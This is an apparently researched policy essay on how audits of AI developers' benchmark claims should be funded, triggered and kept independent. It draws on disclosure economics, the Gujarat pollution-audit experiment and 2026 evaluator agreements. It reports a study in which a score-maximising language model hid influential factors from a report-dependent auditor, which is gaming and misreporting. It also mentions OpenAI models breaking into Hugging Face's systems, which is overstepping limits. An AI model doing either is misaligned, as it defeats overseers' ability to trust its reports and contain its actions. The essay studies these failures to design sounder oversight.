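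So the conditional rule would tend to bring in weaker challenges than the requester-pays rule, because it lowers the hospital's threshold from 67% to 40%. It would screen out weak challenges only compared with the developer-pays rule, under which asking is free. A rule closer to Florida's would also make the hospital reimburse the developer for responding to a failed challenge. If responding cost $50,000, the hospital's threshold would rise from 40% to 45%.

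## How might developers and challengers exploit the rule?

A developer can avoid the audit bill without reporting accurately. If its model solves only 55% of the 500 tasks, it can leave the score out of the launch post or write that the model "performs strongly on real programming work". Either way, an auditor would have no reported score to contradict.

The risk of a false finding gives even a developer with accurate scores a reason to publish fewer of them. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a $200,000 audit, false findings cost an accurate developer an average of $800 per score, or $4,800 if a finding also brings $1 million in other losses. A company would still announce a record coding score, but it might not publish the results of a bias test that no customer has asked for.

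### Why silence doesn't always look bad

In theory, buyers should treat a developer's silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in 1981, as Dranove and Jin explain in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010). Suppose five developers have models that solve 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the tasks, and the hospital knows these scores but not which model has which. If nobody publishes, the hospital expects each model to solve 70%, so the developer at 90% publishes. The four unpublished scores now average 65%, so the developers at 80% and 70% publish too. The remaining two average 55%, so the developer at 60% publishes, and the hospital can infer that the last model scored 50%.

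The argument assumes that publishing is free, that every seller knows its own quality, that quality has a single measure, and that buyers notice when a seller stays silent and draw the right conclusion. These assumptions fit AI evaluations badly. The database Reuel and colleagues built for *Evaluation Cards* covers 635 benchmarks. No developer could be expected to run them all, so a missing score may mean that the developer got a bad result or that it never ran the test.

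A conditional cost rule also adds to the cost of publishing. Dranove and Jin note that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose. They give the example of hospitals, which often advertise a high ranking but say nothing about an average one.

Buyers may not be suspicious enough either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients were too trusting when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys one AI model every few years gets little such feedback.

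### Claims too vague to be wrong

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested what happens when people can be vague. A sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who had to guess the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

In one version, senders could name any range that included the true number. A sender with a 2 would typically say the number was between 2 and 5. A careful receiver should guess 2, because a sender with a 3 would have started the range at 3. A naive receiver takes the middle of the range and guesses 3.5.

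In the other version, senders had to give the exact number or say nothing. Fewer of them disclosed, but the messages were easier to interpret. If half the receivers are naive, the model behind the experiment predicts that only senders with a 0 or 1 will stay silent. Compared with allowing ranges, the exact rule would reduce naive receivers' average error from 1.25 to 0.67 but raise careful receivers' average error from zero to 0.17. In the experiment, the exact rule improved accuracy overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only among senders who acted in their own financial interest.

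An AI developer's version of "between 2 and 5" might be "over 65%" or "between 60% and 90%". A re-run that gives 66% is consistent with both. The remedy is to require an exact score beside every range or slogan, and to have the auditor check that score against a tolerance the developer didn't choose. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main tester of consumer products, similarly bars companies from advertising its summary grade, such as "very good", without also giving the precise mark.

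Developers could still publish a margin of error, so this remedy puts very little burden on honest ones. Its main drawback is that developers who can't be vague may choose to say nothing, as some senders did in the experiment.

### Have developers become less open?

Developers already leave a lot undisclosed, even without audit costs to avoid. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6.

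Some of this decline probably comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, whereas in 2024 the companies had submitted their own reports. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher. But some of the decline is real. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it didn't.

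The index also covers much more than evaluations. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their main models, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

There is more direct evidence of a decline in evaluations of social impact. Reuel and colleagues studied 186 developer release reports and found that reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and declining. In interviews, developers' staff indicated that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or the company needs them for compliance.

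The researchers collected those reports between July and October 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is thinner. *Evaluation Cards* found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation it looked for, but a single measurement can't show a trend. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, which suggests that at least one leading developer is still publishing a great deal.

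### Requiring the same form from everyone

A law or purchase contract could require every developer to run a short list of tests and report the results on the same form, with the model version, harness, settings and number of runs. A developer could no longer omit a bad score and appear never to have run the test, because leaving a result blank would be a violation.

The form has to be very specific, because two developers could both write "MATH" on it and mean different tests. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks. That number is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

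Reuel and colleagues accept partly completed entries in their format because few people have adopted documentation that takes a lot of work to fill in. On a mandatory form, the important fields can't be left blank, which is a good reason to keep the form short.

Mandatory reporting also has unintended effects. Dranove and Jin warn that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. An AI developer could likewise run fewer tests if the rule covered only the tests it chose to run, so the rule has to require testing as well as reporting. Dranove and Jin also cite evidence that report cards led some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Developers might similarly train their models for the required tests and neglect everything else. Changing the questions regularly would help, but someone would have to pay for writing new ones.

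### Auditing what developers didn't report

If auditors check only published scores, developers can avoid audits by publishing less. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar problem in language models that explain their own decisions, so its results apply to companies only by analogy.

In their setup, a model answers a question and rates how much each factor in the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. An auditor then changes one factor at a time and records how often the answer changes. The auditor can't afford to check everything, and the model loses points when its rating differs from the auditor's estimate. If the auditor checks a factor n times, the expected penalty is

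(r − t)² + t(1 − t)/n

where r is the model's rating and t is the factor's true influence. The second part comes from noise in the auditor's estimate, so even a truthful model loses points. For a factor that changes the answer half the time, three checks give an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5/3, or about 0.083, for a truthful rating.

If the auditor mostly checks the factors that a model rated as important, the model can rate a factor at zero to avoid the check and lose nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that truthful reporting isn't the only best strategy under this rule when at least two factors have an influence strictly between 0 and 1. In a simulation, an agent that maximized its score hid 36.9% of the factors that mattered. A bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the agent a reason to exaggerate factors that had no influence.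 Paying AI developers for each score they publish could fail in a similar way.

Truthful reporting becomes the single best strategy if the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the report. Combining audits that depend on the report with audits that don't can also work. Zhang and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is better than complete silence when a large enough share of audits is reserved for factors chosen regardless of the report. The theorem doesn't rule out smaller distortions, but in the simulation, reserving 10% of audits this way led to truthful reports about 98% of the time without increasing the total number of audits.

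The right share depends on how noisy the audits are. Suppose a question has five factors, three of which have no influence, and the auditor checks each factor three times. If each of the two influential factors changes the answer 90% of the time, the formula in the proof requires a reserve of more than 8.5%. If each changes the answer only half the time, the reserve has to exceed 45%. Copying the 10% into a law on AI audits would therefore be a mistake.

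The analogy also fails for unreported results, because a rating of zero is a claim that can be false, while a company that says nothing has made no claim. Under a conditional cost rule, an auditor who tested an unreported ability would have no error to confirm and nobody to bill. Reserved audits therefore work best with a mandatory form, which makes an omission a violation. Without one, a public body could still pay for the test and publish the score, which would at least remove the benefit of hiding it.

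Suppose the public body has $2 million a year for audits and reserves 10%. The $200,000 would pay for 40 re-runs at $5,000 each, or only one audit that includes a search for omitted runs. That money would also be unavailable for auditing scores that somebody has a reason to doubt.

### Correcting a score before the audit

A developer that finds its own mistake should have a reason to admit it. Kaplow and Shavell argue in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that people who report their own violations should pay about what they would have expected to pay if they had kept quiet. Violations are then no more attractive than before, and the authority saves the cost of investigating the people who come forward.

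For an 8-point overstatement and a $200,000 audit, the amount depends on when the developer corrects the score.

| When the developer corrects the score | Chance of a bill if it stays silent | Expected bill if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone requests an audit | 8.5% | $17,000 |
| After a request, but before the audit | 85% | $170,000 |
| After a confirmed error | 100% | $200,000 |

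Kaplow and Shavell similarly recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one once they have a lot.

A correction period could give the developer ten working days to check its logs after the challenger submits its preliminary evidence. The developer could then either correct the score and pay a fixed charge, or stand by the score and face the audit under the conditional rule. Part of the charge would reimburse the challenger for its preliminary test.

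A developer with an accurate score would expect to pay only $8,000 if it stood by the score, because of the 4% false-finding rate. If the charge for correcting a score at this stage were between $8,000 and $170,000, developers with false scores would correct them and those with accurate scores would refuse. But a low charge would do less to deter exaggeration. If the charge were $10,000, a developer could exaggerate its score, wait for a challenge and then correct the score, at an expected cost of $1,000.

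Honest mistakes deserve more leniency, at least in the first days after publication. Anthropic corrected its Fable 5 card within two days, and charging $17,000 for that would be counterproductive. However, scores get the most attention at launch, so a free correction period would also let a developer advertise 78% for two weeks and then quietly correct it to 70%. One compromise is to make early corrections free only if nobody has requested an audit, the developer posts the correction everywhere it made the claim, and it hasn't made a similar correction recently. Corrections smaller than the tolerance could always be free.

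Some developers would still keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell point out that people may not know they have broken a rule, may underestimate the chance of getting caught, or may know that their violation is unusually hard to detect. The last reason could easily apply to a developer with a confidential harness. The correction period also delays the audit and warns the developer that one may be coming, so the developer should have to preserve its logs from the day it receives notice.

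### Challengers with other motives

A rival might challenge a score it believes is accurate just to waste the developer's time. These nuisance challenges are a bigger risk when audits are cheap. Suppose responding to a challenge costs the developer $50,000. If the audit costs $200,000, the rival can expect to pay $192,000 to inflict about $58,000 in costs. If the audit is a $5,000 re-run, the rival can expect to pay only $4,800, and the developer still loses about $50,000.

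One remedy is a deposit that the challenger loses if the score holds up. With a $25,000 deposit, the rival's expected cost for the $5,000 re-run rises to $28,800. But the deposit also discourages other challengers. A hospital that values a confirmed error at $300,000 would need to be 9% sure of winning to justify a challenge, up from less than 2% without the deposit. A researcher who values one at $20,000 would need to be 60% sure, up from 20%.

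The deposit could apply only to the developer's competitors, but a competitor might then ask a friendly researcher to make the request. To prevent this, challengers would have to disclose who was funding them, and somebody would have to check those disclosures. It may be better to reduce the developer's burden by requiring it to keep orderly logs from the start and limiting what the auditor can demand for a simple re-run.

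A rival could gain more from publicizing an audit than from wasting the developer's time. If customers hear that a score is under audit, some may delay a purchase, even if the auditor later confirms the score. Keeping requests confidential until the auditor reaches a finding would prevent this, but other buyers would rely on a doubtful score in the meantime.

A rival might also bring a challenge to learn how the developer's harness or unreleased model works. The auditor can withhold those details and tell the challenger only the finding, as AHRI does with heating equipment. The public then has less evidence for judging the auditor's work, so a second auditor with full access becomes more important.

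Developers could also arrange challenges to their own scores. If the rules allow only one audit per reported result, an ally could request a quick check of the logs to block a more thorough audit later. The limit should therefore apply only to repeating the same check. A developer with a controversial score might then have to go through several audits, however.

### One bill for very different companies

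A $200,000 audit bill is 10% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $2 million and 0.001% for one that earns $20 billion. A small developer with an accurate score might stop publishing results because it couldn't afford the bill if an audit wrongly found against it. The table compares the plain rule with two alternatives, a cap on the bill and a charge that rises with revenue.

| Annual revenue | Plain conditional rule | Bill capped at 1% of revenue | Charge of 0.1% of revenue |
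|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| $200 million | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $20 billion | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |

The cap protects the small developer but cuts the deterrent from its audit bill by 90%, to about $1,600 for an 8-point overstatement. This matters because a small company looking for investors may gain a lot from a false score. Someone also has to pay the other $180,000. A public body or pooled fund would be a better choice than the hospital, because customers would have little reason to challenge small developers if they had to pay the difference.

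A charge of 0.1% of revenue would matter to the large developer because it would add about $1.6 million to the expected cost of an 8-point overstatement, far more than the $300,000 profit from the contract in the earlier example. But $19.8 million of the $20 million charge would be unrelated to the cost of the audit. The charge would therefore be a fine, and a legislature would have to authorize it as one and decide whether an honest mistake deserved it. False findings would also cost an accurate large developer an average of $80,000 per published score, giving it a much stronger reason to publish less.

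Revenue can be a misleading measure too. A new AI company may have billions from investors and hardly any sales, which is a good reason to also consider AI spending, as the FRONTIER Act does. A large company could also publish results through a small subsidiary unless the rule counted the whole group's revenue.

If a small developer could afford the bill eventually but not all at once, letting it pay in installments would preserve more of the deterrent than capping what it owes. Whoever advanced the money would lose some of it when a developer went out of business before finishing its payments.

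## How can the auditor stay independent of whoever pays?

A developer can bear the cost of a $60,000 audit without hiring the auditor if someone else chooses and pays the auditor, then bills the developer. The auditor's independence depends less on who ultimately bears the cost than on who chooses the auditor, who pays it directly and whether the amount varies with the finding.

### Reasons to be lenient

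Suppose the developer hires the auditor for eight audits a year and pays the same fee whatever the auditor finds. If the auditor makes a profit of $10,000 on each audit, it would lose $80,000 a year if it confirmed an error and the developer dropped it as a result. A conditional cost rule would add to the pressure. The developer would avoid a $60,000 bill each time the auditor cleared a false score, so it would have another reason to look for a lenient auditor.

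Critics of this arrangement usually point to credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid rating agencies to say how safe they were. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. The government certified the agencies, but a strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for inaccurate ratings were years away and never threatened the agencies' survival.

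Some statistical evidence supports this account. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

An auditor can also have financial ties to a developer beyond the audit fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. The paper warns that AI assessors who used to work for a developer may still hold shares in it that they can't yet sell, and that others may hope for a job there.

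### Reasons to be harsh

A badly designed conditional rule creates the opposite problem. An auditor who can collect a fee only from developers found in error loses money on every accurate score it checks.

Such an auditor could tilt the result without falsifying anything, by running the test several times and reporting only the score it prefers, much as a developer might publish the best of ten runs. In the earlier example with 500 tasks and a 5-point tolerance, an auditor who runs the test once will wrongly fault about 4% of accurate reports. If the auditor runs it three times and reports only the lowest score, that rises to about 10%. A lenient auditor could instead report the highest of three runs, and would then catch an 8-point overstatement about 69% of the time instead of 85%.

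Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents this trick, but an auditor has other judgments to make. A fee that doesn't depend on the finding removes the reward for harshness. The FRONTIER Act would require such a fee for audits of developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks. The auditor would still have an interest in being hired again, so someone other than the developer also has to choose the auditor.

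### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a package of changes like these in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years and can lose it for false reports. Despite these rules, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Plants paid only about $480 for an average audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800.

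The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
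- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The table shows the approximate shares of readings within the legal limits, calculated from the study's estimates for eight pollutants.

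| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the ordinary system, many false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of repeat readings. Under the reforms, the auditors' share fell to 39%, compared with 14% of repeat readings, so some false reporting continued.

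Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants where a central fund paid them. The improvement therefore wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the reformed system.

The plants also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The average effect depends partly on a few very high readings. When the researchers capped these, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and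 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good evidence that the readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which reform had the largest effect. Random assignment, central payment and repeat readings all began together at the same plants, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The accuracy bonus came a year later, after which the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the estimate relies on assumptions about how pollution was already changing.

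The researchers also think that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and report whatever the plant wanted. The study therefore offers little support for an AI auditing program that copies only the central payment.

The reforms cost roughly $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, although the researchers call these figures far from definitive. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, Gujarat's regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

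The accuracy bonus matters especially under a conditional cost rule because, in principle, it discourages auditors from being too harsh as well as too lenient. It would be harder to use for AI evaluations, where two honest runs of the 500-task test differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time. A bonus based on a single repeat would mostly reward luck, so it would have to be based on the auditor's record over many audits. The study also did not test a rule that charged plants for failing an audit.

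### A fund that chooses and pays auditors

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pooled fund that resembles the Gujarat system. A law would require AI companies to pay sliding-scale fees in advance. One body would decide which independent verification organizations (IVOs) were qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign and pay them. Companies could object to an IVO with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't pick the one most likely to approve of them.

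IVOs would bid for work by submitting evaluation plans. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that met its technical and security requirements, and would pay the winning IVO as it completed agreed steps. An IVO couldn't earn more for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

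If a quality review found that an IVO's conclusions lacked support, the IVO would pay for the reanalysis or extra testing. Whether this makes auditors stricter or more lenient depends on which audits get reviewed. Developers will probably contest most findings against them, while few people will complain about a clean result. If only complaints triggered reviews, auditors would take less risk by approving doubtful scores. Kalkar and colleagues would also review some audits at random, which should reduce this bias.

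Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the competition that is supposed to make private auditors improve their methods. Competitive bidding would preserve some of that competition, but a committee choosing among the bids might keep picking firms it already knows. Losing competition matters less for re-running a published test than for inventing new ones. A more immediate problem is that many of the institutions in Kalkar and colleagues' plan don't exist yet, as they acknowledge.

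A voluntary fund could start sooner. Koivula and Tlaie suggested in 2025 that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would cover about 166 audits at $60,000 each. But a company could stop contributing after an embarrassing finding, so the nonprofit would have its own reason to be lenient.

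### Two verifiers, only one chosen by the developer

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would let developers choose one of their verifiers. Under the plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, government examiners do all the work at first, because ARI doesn't think a healthy market for independent verification organizations (IVOs) exists. Once there are enough accredited IVOs in an area of risk, the developer chooses one to work alongside the government. In the final phase, the developer chooses one IVO and the government assigns another.

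The fees for both would pass through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also limit how much of an IVO's revenue could come from one developer and require periodic rotation. The regulator would review any two examinations that differed markedly, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. A verifier chosen by the developer would therefore know that another verifier might expose its leniency.

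Having two auditors examine the same result costs more than having one, and the auditors might avoid scrutiny by reporting results close to each other's. For a benchmark score, the regulator could prevent that by keeping each auditor's result secret until both have submitted theirs. It would also need to decide how far the two results may differ, since honest runs vary by chance.

ARI designed the plan to check whether developers follow their safety frameworks, which is a much larger job than checking one score. Two full audits of every disputed benchmark result would be excessive. A second auditor would make more sense for random checks and disputed findings.

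### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer that trusts a developer's safety results too readily may have to pay for the resulting harm. LawAI, a research institute that republished the essay, compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets no reward for also protecting the neighbors, but an insurer that covers most of the neighborhood benefits from that added protection.

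Insurers would first need reliable information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature but never developed the verification needed to make customers reduce their risks. A 2026 piece in Fortune argues that independent verification has to come first, because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk.

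AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. A legal requirement to buy insurance won't help if nobody wants to sell it. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns, so its incentive to be careful may be weakest for the worst disasters.

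Insurance would also do little about an exaggerated coding score, which might cost a hospital money without leading to an insured claim. For safety results, an insurer could be a useful challenger, since it would have the money to request an audit and a reason to want one. It shouldn't perform the audit itself, because it might use a confirmed error to raise a premium or refuse a claim.

### Evaluators who take no fee

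METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies, has shown that an evaluator can work with a developer and still criticize it in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

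But an evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money may still need the developer to grant it access. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful if they want developers to give them access again, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar concern after investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators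 had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field of evaluation. Evaluators would need both a pooled fund, which could replace donations, and a legal right of access, which would make them less dependent on developers' goodwill.

### Adding a conditional cost rule to a pooled fund

With a pooled fund, developers don't pay their auditors directly, but the fund on its own gives them little reason to report accurately, because they all pay the fees whether their scores are right or wrong. A conditional cost rule could give them more reason. The fund would pay the auditor a fixed $60,000 in advance and try to recover it afterwards.

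| Who requested the audit | If the score holds up | After a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The hospital reimburses the fund | The developer reimburses the fund |
| The fund, at random | Fees from all developers cover the cost | The developer reimburses the fund |

The auditor would receive the same amount in every case. The hospital wouldn't have to pay $60,000 before the audit, but it might still owe it later.

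Charging the hospital much less for an unsuccessful challenge could attract too many requests. If any finding against the developer were worth $300,000 to the hospital and a failed challenge cost it only $10,000, it would gain on average from any audit with more than a 3% chance of a finding. Accurate scores have a 4% chance of a false finding, so the hospital would gain on average even from challenging those. A low charge would therefore work only if somebody screened the requests, for example by requiring preliminary evidence.

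Reimbursements would cover only a small part of the cost of random audits. In the earlier example, where ten of 100 audited results are overstated, auditors confirm about 12 errors. At $60,000 per audit, developers would reimburse about $720,000 of the $6 million cost, and the regular fees would have to cover the other $5.3 million. If the fund also repeated 20% of the audits, as in Gujarat, that could add as much as $1.2 million to the cost.

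The arrangement could also move the conflict of interest from the auditor to the fund. An administrator short of money might prefer auditors who find many errors. To prevent this, a public body could fix the fund's budget in advance and use any reimbursements to reduce all developers' fees the following year. With 20 developers sharing equally, one $60,000 payment would reduce each fee by $3,000, which is too little for a rival to care about. The panel that hears appeals should have no role in managing the fund's money.

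Kalkar and colleagues don't propose this combination, but it is compatible with their ban on paying IVOs more for finding failures, because the reimbursement would go to the fund.

### What developers have agreed to since September 2026

Developers have promised more outside evaluation since September, but they still choose the evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

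On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

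Trump called the US AI accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. It also didn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Kalkar and colleagues criticize it for endorsing self-regulation that lets developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

In October, the main dispute was over what embedded evaluators could publish. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publication as recently as October 5. The companies were worried about trade secrets, but the information they want to protect can also be evidence of how risky a model is.

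Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before had control over their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

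The talks also covered a ban on evaluators working inside two AI companies at the same time. This would help protect secrets but make an evaluator more dependent on a single developer, which ARI's revenue limit is meant to prevent. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire left some of these disagreements unresolved. Zvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm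 something, Apollo can say so.

These terms give Apollo some protection against censorship, but OpenAI still has considerable influence over who does the work. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams, and that the four organizations have very different terms. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

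There is some agreement on funding. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Making evaluations mandatory is more contentious. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. That is a serious concern for a broad review that depends on staff cooperation, but less so for an audit of a single score, where the law could specify which records the developer has to provide and how many times the auditor has to run the test.
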